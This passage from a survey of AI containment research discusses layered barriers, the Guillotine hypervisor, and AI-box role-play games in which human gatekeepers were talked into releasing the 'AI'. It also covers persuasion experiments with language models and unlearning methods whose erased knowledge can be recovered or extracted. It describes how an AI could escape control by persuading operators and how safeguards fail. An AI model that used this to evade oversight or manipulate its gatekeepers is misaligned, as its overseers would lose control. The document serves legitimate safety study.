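A year later, Babcock and colleagues saw no reason to think any existing tool could withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. They repeated the computer security maxim that anyone can invent a system they cannot break themselves, and wanted years of independent review before anyone relied on a container. The two papers are consistent only if several flawed barriers together can be far more secure than any one of them alone.

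### Barriers that fail together

Suppose that an AI is behind three barriers, and that each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a shared fault, with a probability of 0.1%, that defeats all three at once. The chance of complete failure becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

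or about one in a thousand. The shared fault is ten times less likely than the failure of any single barrier, yet it makes the whole arrangement a thousand times less reliable. A fourth barrier of the same quality would improve the first figure to one in a hundred million and leave the second almost unchanged, assuming that the shared fault defeats it too.

A team with three decent barriers should probably look for faults they share instead of building a fourth. One password might open all three, or one person might have the authority to switch them all off. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend barriers that work in different ways. They also recommend intrusion detection in the outer layers, so that an AI that gets through one barrier sets off an alarm before it can work on the next.

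The calculation's failure rates of 1% make sense for random accidents, but an AI that wanted to get out would look for the weak point and keep trying. A rate that engineers measured in normal use could therefore be far too low.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) presents the most detailed of these layered designs, a hypervisor for confining AI. A hypervisor is a system that runs another program and controls its access to the machine. Ordinary hypervisors often share processors and memory with the program they confine, so traces of activity can leak between them. Guillotine would give the AI its own processor cores and memory, with no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores would handle all the AI's input and output, and could pause the AI, read its memory, clear any hidden traces of its activity and cut its power. The designers also intend to block self-improvement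 by preventing the AI from creating new executable code while it runs.

The operators could choose among six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|
| Standard | It runs normally, with all input and output under the hypervisor's control |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its input or output, or keeps more detailed logs |
| Severed | It loses all input and output but stays powered, so that people can examine it |
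| Offline | It loses power, and the cables disconnect physically but reversibly |
| Decapitation | The disconnection damages the cables, so that somebody must replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the whole installation |

The software can move the AI to a stricter isolation level by itself but never to a looser one. If the hypervisor's cores and the control console lose contact, the system goes offline. Otherwise, three of seven administrators must agree to tighten the isolation, and five must agree to loosen it.

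An AI that has persuaded four of the seven administrators still can't get its restrictions loosened, because that takes five votes, and the other three can shut it down. If it had a 10% chance of persuading each administrator independently, it would persuade at least five about once in 5,700 attempts. But if the same argument works either on all of them or on none, the chance is 10%, and requiring five votes adds no protection. Seven colleagues who share an office, an employer and a deadline may be close to the second case.

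Guillotine is a proposal, and its weakest component is the detector meant to catch the AI misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues treat this detector as a black box and include it among the parts that everyone must trust. The missing wires are more reassuring, because their absence restricts the AI whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Mickens and colleagues admit that they are speculating about a kind of AI that did not exist when they wrote. They also expect Guillotine to raise operating costs, so they want laws that require it for dangerous models, with in-person inspections and reduced liability for companies that comply.

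### Resets, rations and small computers

Resetting an AI after every task, in the spirit of Lampson's rule, limits how much it can prepare. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, proposes a limit on the number of tasks. If each use has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the uses are independent, the chance of getting through n uses safely is

(1 − p)^n

Turchin gives the example of an AI that answers 1,000 questions, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, which leaves about a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens. At 10,000 questions, that chance falls to 37%. Turchin thinks containment is bound to fail eventually, so people should save the most capable AI for a few very hard problems and use narrower systems for everything else.

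The formula depends on the resets, because p may rise with each question if the AI remembers earlier ones. But a reset also restores any flaw the AI started with. If the AI has a harmful aim in one use, it will have the same aim in the next, so the uses may succeed or fail together, like barriers with a shared fault.

Nobody knows p, the chance that a single use causes a catastrophe. To be 95% confident from testing alone that p is below 1 in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 uses without a catastrophe. That is thirty times the number of uses Turchin would allow, and each test would carry the same risk as a real use. Developers would have to estimate p from weaker systems or from theory instead, and a capable AI might not resemble the weaker systems.

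The number of uses is also a poor measure of exposure. Turchin suggests asking an oracle, just once, to write the code for a narrow AI that searches for life-extending drugs. This would save questions, but a program of 10,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, contains over three million bits, and people would run it. Twenty yes/no answers seem much safer than this single use, so a limit on the number of questions should come with a limit on the length of the answers.

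In a 2018 paper on what they called artificial stupidity, Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed limiting an AI's memory and computing power, or handicapping it on particular tasks, so that it performs no better than a person. Turchin sees such limits mainly as a way to stop self-improvement, since an AI that can't improve itself can't become intelligent enough to defeat the other barriers. He also thinks an AI that built a working model of itself would more than double its use of computing power. Under a tight cap, it would have trouble building such a model and even more trouble hiding it.

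Bostrom's dilemma about stunting applies to these proposals, and the right cap is hard to find because nobody knows how many gigabytes correspond to a human mind. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware, so a cap that was safe when it was set may be too loose two years later. A cap on one computer does little if the AI can use others, so the limit on memory depends on the limit on connections.

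*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, describes an AI agent designed to have no reason to escape. The agent is in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards. It cares only about its total reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. Anything it arranged in the outside world could therefore bring rewards only after the episode was over, so it has no motive to persuade the operator to go out and build it an army, for example. The agent does remember earlier episodes and learn from them, so this isn't a memory limit in the ordinary sense.

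Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove, under several assumptions, that such an agent eventually stops seeking outside power, with a probability the designers can make high. The room must prevent the agent from affecting anything outside before the episode ends. The agent must also learn where its rewards come from. A mistaken theory, in which the reward depends on something that happens outside after the door opens, could fit all its past experience equally well. To address this, they penalize theories that take more memory to compute, and they assume that a theory of the room alone takes less than one that includes the outside world. A correct theory must also be among those the agent considers. The result doesn't cover early episodes, before the agent has learned enough, and the idealized agent would need far more computing power than anyone could supply.

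The memory assumption is plausible because a room is simpler than a planet. The assumption about the room is harder to accept because it is what people disagree about in debates over containment. The result shows that a box might remove an AI's motive as well as its opportunity, if the AI's goals have the right form, but it doesn't help with building the room.

### Can existing safeguards stop a superintelligence?

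Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, researchers at the American think tank RAND, are more optimistic than most writers on the subject. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report of the same name, they argue that a superintelligence would still face the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and hypothesize that engineers can build reliable safeguards on those limits. The full report goes further and suggests that many existing safeguards that keep people away from information might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. Because these safeguards protect the things an AI might attack, they could help even against a system that somebody had released on purpose.

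In one example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Greater intelligence wouldn't help AIvan break this encryption, because for every possible message of the same length, some key would have produced the text AIvan intercepted. The text therefore gives AIvan no reason to prefer one of those messages to another.

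However, Alice and Bob both need the key, and somebody has to deliver it and keep it safe. The main published objection to the report is that safeguards people can already beat are a poor choice for stopping something much cleverer. Human attackers have got past air gaps, and they can get around encryption by deceiving the people who hold the keys. Critics add that engineers would need years to test their defenses repeatedly, and that AI might improve too quickly to allow this.

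The objection is strong against the claim about existing safeguards but weaker against the claim about fundamental limits, because deceiving staff doesn't change the mathematics of the one-time pad. That mathematics protects only the message in transit, though, and AIvan would presumably attack something else. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to make attacks slow, expensive and easy to notice, and don't claim that perfect defense is possible. They point out that persuasion may fail and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. They would also require several people to approve any dangerous step, which could help a great deal if those people check the facts separately, but hardly at all if they read the same misleading report.

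## Role-play and persuasion experiments with human gatekeepers

An AI without a network connection can still affect the world through the people who read its answers, which is how Vinge's imaginary prisoner escaped. For years, most of the evidence about this kind of influence came from a role-playing game. Researchers have since measured how well real language models persuade people, but none of the participants in those experiments acted as gatekeepers.

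### The AI-box game

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought a sealed computer would be safe because they could always refuse to open it. He offered to play the AI. Nathan Russell, the first gatekeeper, agreed to talk to him in a private text chat for at least two hours that March. Yudkowsky promised Russell $10 if he kept the AI contained until the end, but Russell released it. David McFadzean, who knew that Russell had lost, played for $20 in July and also released it.

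These two games had hardly any rules besides secrecy and the minimum time, so Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. The person playing the AI may lie but can't offer real money or make real threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Accepting a dangerous blueprint from the AI or allowing it a limited internet connection doesn't count.

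By his own account, Yudkowsky played three more games after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. Five games are too few to tell whether larger stakes make gatekeepers firmer. Both of the small-stakes gatekeepers gave in and only one of the other three did, but if three of the five were going to give in whatever the stakes, there was a 30% chance that both small-stakes gatekeepers would be among them.

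Other players had mixed results. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. He won often but not always, according to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*. A player known as Tuxedage reached three wins and three losses, winning two of five games as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he wrote that wins for the AI were the exception.

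Before two of his losses, Tuxedage put his chances of winning at 90% and 85%, while his opponents put them at 2% and less than 1%. Afterwards, both gatekeepers thought they had come close to losing, and guessed that he would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes being equally sure of winning, then releasing the housemate who played the AI after about four hours, with no money at stake.

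### What a release shows

The games are good evidence that people who firmly decide to refuse don't always do so. Some gatekeepers who were certain they would refuse gave in to another human within an evening, so a gatekeeper's confidence is a poor reason to trust a container.

We can't tell from these experiments how often a real gatekeeper would give in, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players were self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who recommended boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded, while Tuxedage took the highest bidders. People who pay $300 for somebody to try to manipulate them are probably not much like the staff of a data center. The published record may also exaggerate how often gatekeepers released the AI. One reader of Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others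 had done the same.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that readers couldn't say they would have resisted the particular argument used. He had a point, since a different argument might have worked on them. But without the transcripts, readers also can't learn why the gatekeeper gave in. Someone who already worried about AI might release it to publicize the danger, which would make no sense with a real AI. Another of Datawitch's readers suggested a sensible compromise, in which a trusted outsider would read the chat and report only whether the gatekeeper had a motive like this. Outsiders have read the logs of some of Tuxedage's games, but they reported only that the players had followed the rules.

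The experiments had no control group. Some gatekeepers might open the box out of curiosity or tiredness, whatever the AI player typed. To test this, an experimenter could randomly assign volunteers to an AI player who argues for release or one who discusses an unrelated topic, such as gardening, and compare how often each group opens the box.

The game was also easier for the AI than a real escape would be in some ways, and harder in others. A gatekeeper who gave in lost at most some money and released nothing dangerous. But a real AI might be much cleverer than Yudkowsky, have years instead of hours, and offer benefits the gatekeeper could actually receive. Nobody knows which difference matters more. The rules also removed two ordinary precautions. The gatekeeper had to decide alone, and if he asked for a week to think, the AI player could declare that the week had passed.

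### Experiments with real models

Language models have improved quickly at persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), people debated either GPT-4 or another person online. GPT-4 was slightly more persuasive than the humans when it had no personal information about its opponent, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

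Two years later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned each participant an AI or human persuader, and the researchers didn't tell participants which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, providing a baseline that the AI-box games lack.

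All the human debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more the better they did relative to the AI. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

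| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

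The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and none of the 275 estimates was above the AI average. Coaching made the debaters about one point more persuasive, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a plausible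 range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

### Persuading the public and persuading an operator

Getting a stranger to give 21 pence to a children's charity is very different from getting a trained operator to break a rule. The participants had little to lose and no instructions to resist, whereas an operator might lose a job and would have been told what to refuse and why. Opinion also moves by degrees, but the decision to open a container is all or nothing, so an operator whose willingness to open it rises from 2 to 15 on a 100-point scale would still refuse.

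However, the AI also persuaded many participants who started out opposed to a proposal. Of those who talked to the AI, 48% ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead over the humans was 7.0 points with less-informed participants and 5.4 points with better-informed ones.

People can also change their minds without changing what they do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models allowed to lie could substantially raise people's belief in conspiracy theories. This had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote, and later corrections reversed the change in belief. The donation experiment shows that an AI can also prompt action, at least when the action costs no more than a pound.

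Unlike these participants, an operator may deal with the same system every day. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people complied less over repeated interactions once the AI's unreliability became apparent. An operator who has watched a system make mistakes for months may therefore be fairly hard to fool. But an AI that had given good advice for a year would have lost no trust, and its first bad advice might look much like the rest. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

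The closest real case involved Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a survey of persuasion by AI, recounts how Google asked him to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. During his conversations with LaMDA in 2022, he became convinced that it was sentient. His supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and Lemoine went public.

It seems a model can win over the person testing it without any plan to do so. But Lemoine responded by talking to the press, which is far from releasing anything, and one case doesn't show how many other testers remained unconvinced.

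Averages are also the wrong measure of a container's security, because a container fails if one person gives in once. Suppose that 200 employees can each open it alone, and that each has an independent 1% chance of being persuaded to do so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them opens it that year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

### Limits on contact

The simplest remedy is to let fewer people open the container. With five such employees instead of 200, the same calculation gives about 5%.

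Developers can also limit how much the AI writes and how fast it replies. In the debating experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its effect on opinion fell by about 30%. The researchers think the AI's advantage comes mainly from how much information it can deliver in one conversation.

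That still left an AI as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and people without that background have won the AI-box game. Limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers leaves it almost no room to argue, but also rules out most of what people want from a language model.

Requiring a second person's approval should help, as the case of Lemoine's supervisor illustrates. Yudkowsky suggested versions of his game with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them. The second person should preferably never talk to the AI, so that they hear its case only from a colleague. In the 2026 experiments, ordinary people were less than half as persuasive as the AI. But those people were strangers to their audience, and a trusted colleague might be more persuasive, so the second person should check the facts independently.

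Colleagues may also come to share sympathies for the AI. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) discusses an AI that arrives in a message from another civilization and runs on an isolated computer on the moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The paper argues that even under military discipline, the staff would have their own feelings about the AI, and a cult could form around its promises. If two gatekeepers belonged to that cult, requiring approval from both would add little protection.

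A compulsory delay might be the easiest precaution. One gatekeeper who had released Tuxedage said after some thought that he no longer stood by the decision. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

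It doesn't help if the effect of persuasion fades after somebody has opened the container, so the delay has to come before the decision takes effect. The follow-up doesn't show how long the delay should be, because a change of mind that disappears within ten months may still be strong after a week. The operator would also have to stop talking to the AI during the delay, or the AI could keep renewing the effect.

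## Experiments on erasing knowledge from a trained model

Machine unlearning is appealing because an AI can't reveal information it doesn't have, however persuasive it is. Developers can't just delete the weights that store knowledge of a dangerous subject, because other subjects use the same weights. Instead, they train the finished model further to try to remove that knowledge.

### Forgetting by further training

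The developers first collect a forget set of text covering what the model should lose and a retain set covering what it should keep. They then adjust the weights so that the model gets worse on the forget set and stays the same on the retain set. Finally, they test the model on the subject matter of both sets.

The simplest way to damage a subject is to run training backwards, moving each weight in the direction that increases the error. This tends to damage everything else too. A method called gradient difference therefore minimizes

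L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's prediction errors on the two sets. The number α sets how strongly to protect the retained material. A large α keeps the rest of the model intact but weakens the forgetting.

### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a common test for dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Questions about actual weapons would have helped people with malicious aims, so experts wrote questions about closely related knowledge. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. A model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public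 questions are a reasonable proxy for more sensitive knowledge.

The same paper introduced representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which scrambles the model's intermediate calculations. Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. RMU picks a fairly early layer and pushes its activations on dangerous text toward a meaningless target, so that later layers receive input they can't use. It minimizes

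L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = E_f [ (1/n) · Σ_t ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² ]

L_retain = E_r [ (1/n) · Σ_t ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- E_f and E_r are averages over the texts in the forget set and the retain set.
- t is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Σ_t adds up the results for all n tokens in a text.
- M_new(t) is the chosen layer's activations for token t in the model that the developers are changing. M_old(t) is the same layer's activations in an untouched copy.
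- u is a random list of numbers with a total length of 1, which stays the same throughout. The number c sets how far away the target is.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists: subtract them, square each difference and add up the squares.
- α again sets the strength of the protection.

Li and colleagues applied this loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and changed weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7. They set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. An earlier version had pushed activations toward those of a novice in the subject. They found that the effect came from making the activations larger rather than from the direction, so they switched to a random direction.

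These are the percentages of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology (part of MMLU) | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
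| Virology (part of MMLU) | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security (part of MMLU) | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The results in the first three rows of the table were impressive in 2024. Li and colleagues also tried three older methods on Zephyr. One of these lowered the model's score on dangerous biology only to 59.5%, while cutting a rating of its conversation from 7.33 to 1.00. The newer method, RMU, left that rating at 7.10.

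### Silence and absence

A model that scores near 25% may still have the knowledge but fail to use it in its answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) describe a case in which two researchers published a method for making a model forget Harry Potter. Other researchers then recovered information about the books from the model, partly just by changing the format of the questions.

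Li and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answers from their models' activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, so the researchers concluded that RMU had not merely masked the information. This was too optimistic. RMU works by ruining the activations, so a probe that reads them would do badly even if the weights still held the facts.

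They were more cautious elsewhere in the paper, saying that a method that changes only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they trained an unlearned model further on the forget set for computer security, its score recovered. But the forget set contains the material the model was supposed to lose, so the model could have been learning the subject from scratch.

### Facts that came back without reteaching

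Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to rule out that explanation. They used facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If the launch of Sputnik is in the test group and the retrained model can date it, the date must have stayed in the weights through the unlearning.

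They also defined complete removal exactly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had started in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the date should end up with weights that are no different in any predictable way. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, someone who examined every weight would learn nothing about the date.

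Deeb and Roger tested three methods, RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3, an open model with eight billion weights. None came close to erasing the facts it targeted. The methods left most of the model's other abilities intact, but for facts from its initial training, retraining brought accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Allowing more damage to the other abilities didn't solve the problem. On the historical dates, accuracy after retraining was still high when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's score on material it was meant to retain to 25%.

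As a check, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the birth years they held back, so the earlier retraining had not simply made the model better at tests.

Facts that a model learned late were easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birth years in an extra round of training and then unlearned them, recovery was below 35% for two of the methods, though still high for RMU. Studies that add invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

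### Measuring what comes back

Deeb and Roger's 88% is a plain ratio of two scores, so it gives a model some credit for guessing. If the original model scored 65%, one that knew nothing would still have a ratio of 38%. A fairer measure of recovery subtracts chance from both scores:

recovery = (score after relearning − chance) / (original score − chance)

Recovery is 0 if the model still scores at chance after relearning and 1 if it regains its original score. With an original score of 65%, a relearned score 88% as high corresponds to a recovery of about 0.8.

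One of Deeb and Roger's own checks makes a good worked example, because they knew where the facts were. They taught a model the invented birth years while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, until it scored 98%. Then they froze that half and applied unlearning to the second half only. The score on the targeted birth years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83% on others. With four possible answers, chance is 25%, so

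recovery = (83 − 25) / (98 − 25) = 58 / 73 ≈ 0.79

The same calculation before retraining gives (35 − 25) / 73, or about 0.14. A tester who stopped there would have reported that 86% of the knowledge was gone. But the layers that had learned the birth years had not changed, so even the retraining test missed some of the remaining knowledge. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that low recovery wouldn't prove removal, since a method might hide each fact in a different place.

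Recovering the erased knowledge also takes some retraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. The model returned to its original level after training on 13 million tokens of biology text, while a model trained without the biology articles from the start needed 85 million. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that harmless training on unrelated tasks can bring suppressed knowledge back, so a developer might undo the removal by accident.

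### Changing the right weights

Later studies have mostly confirmed that unlearning hides knowledge more than it deletes it. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reviews several from 2025 and 2026 in which supposedly erased knowledge returned, possibly because the methods change the wrong weights. Some methods first try to find the weights that store the knowledge, but earlier studies found that doing so had little to do with how well the editing or unlearning worked. Either the location doesn't matter or the tools for finding it are wrong, and nobody could tell which without knowing where a model had stored a fact.

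LACUNA, released in July 2026, gets around this by deciding in advance where the knowledge is stored. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set.

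Researchers can then run any unlearning method on the model and see which weights it alters. The method's score is the probability that its changes single out a randomly chosen weight that stores the forget set rather than a randomly chosen weight that doesn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

SimNPO, a leading method that trains a model away from unwanted answers, scored 0.515 on targeting the right weights when used to remove email addresses from a model with a billion weights. Two methods that first look for the right location did no better. Boglioni and colleagues also tested a simple method, gradient difference, after specifying which weights it should change, and it scored 0.915. SimNPO did almost as well as this version on ordinary tests of forgetting, so testers who looked only at the answers would have had little reason to suspect that it was changing weights almost indiscriminately.

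The methods' results differed when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on other people's details and then asked up to 200 times about each of 100 people the models had been trained to forget. Models treated with the two locating methods leaked many of the email addresses, those treated with SimNPO leaked some, and those treated with the informed method leaked the fewest. Gradient difference had failed badly in Deeb and Roger's experiment, so its success here suggests that location matters. But SimNPO prevented leaks of numerical details just as well as the informed method, so precision can't be the whole explanation.

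This success also may not carry over to ordinary models. The model learned about the invented people in an extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger found that information added late can be easier to remove. Boglioni and colleagues had also chosen which weights would store it. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights hold the information to be removed, and it may not be confined to a small set of them. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that developers with sensitive data might do better to confine it to chosen weights during training.

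### Facts, habits and different models

Developers may also want to remove a habit, such as abusive language. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* that this needs a different loss function from removing dangerous knowledge. Their method for dangerous knowledge is a variant of RMU that compares the directions of activations instead of the distance between them, and adjusts α as it runs. The same loss function reduced toxic language by only 2% or 3%. A separate one, aimed at signs of toxicity in nine layers, reduced it by 6% to 24%.

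Atil and colleagues report less encouraging results for dangerous knowledge. They score each model from 0 to 1 by multiplying a measure of forgetting by a measure of remaining general knowledge, both corrected for guessing. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, but only by 0.01 on Olmo 3 and not at all on Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5. Their own method beat RMU on three of the four models but scored 0.00 on Llama 3.1. The untouched Llama scored 0.29, so the zero almost certainly means that its general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

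Careful tuning might have produced better figures for RMU, but a developer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on the next. Why RMU works is also still unsettled. Li and colleagues attributed its effect to the size of the activations, but the newer variant ignores their size and often does better.

Scores on the original test continue to improve. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that left two models with less of the dangerous knowledge than RMU did and slightly more general knowledge. But it measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP questions, and RMU had already achieved low scores on those when Deeb and Roger recovered the facts.

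### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Unlearning harms the model's grasp of related subjects, whether or not it removes the dangerous knowledge. After RMU, college biology scores fell by only one to five points, but Zephyr and Yi dropped to about the level of guessing in virology, so a nursing student could no longer rely on either for basic questions about viruses. This kind of damage is hard to see in general scores. MMLU covers more than fifty subjects, so virology can lose 26 points while the average falls by about half a point.

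Erasing subjects other than weapons can also damage related knowledge. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr, accuracy on the targeted subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which they had wanted to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Economics was easier to separate from econometrics, which lost only about four points.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU harms knowledge whose representations overlap with those of the target, because it disturbs activations without distinguishing what they represent. Putting ordinary virology in the retain set could help protect it, but this partly conflicts with removing the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets for biology and computing, but found that RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia text, because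 closely related material taught the model some of what it was meant to forget. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

### What partial removal is worth

Defenders of unlearning can reply that most of these failures require somebody to retrain the model. Customers can't do that if the company keeps the weights on its own computers and only lets them send questions. If the company also sells a retraining service, it can apply unlearning again before the customer uses the result. Li and colleagues had this setting in mind, and acknowledged that RMU would not protect a model whose weights anyone could download.

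Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require complete removal, and that making the knowledge hard to reach might be enough. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an automated search for prompts that would extract a dangerous answer succeeded against the original Yi-34B within 50 steps. Against the unlearned version, the search was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours.

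That test used only two questions, and it now looks too easy. According to Deeb and Roger, people working by hand later got harmful information out of a model treated with RMU, without retraining it. Unlearning still makes misuse harder, and some people will give up. But they are likely to be the least skilled, so a method that stops 95% of people may reduce the danger by much less than 95%.

Unlearning helps even less when a model's weights can be downloaded, because one capable person can restore the knowledge and share the restored copy. Unlearning before release may delay misuse, but it isn't enough to show that the release is safe.

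For models that stay on a company's computers, Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned version and letting approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, work with the original. This would deal with much of the damage that unlearning does to neighbouring subjects, if the company can check who its customers are. The company would also have to guard the original as carefully as it would without unlearning.

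## Experiments on withholding knowledge or storing it in a removable part

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. Developers who plan ahead can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, or have the model learn it in a reserved part of the network that they can remove later. Neither method works on a finished model, so developers who change their minds about a subject have to train again from the start.

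### Leaving out documents

A training set for a language model contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore filtered theirs in two stages. They began with a list of terms, such as "pathogen", taken from papers related to biological weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. A classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, could then select which of the remaining documents to discard. Even the most thorough version used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

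They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter discarded every document that the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it used the classifier, which kept nearly half of the flagged documents.

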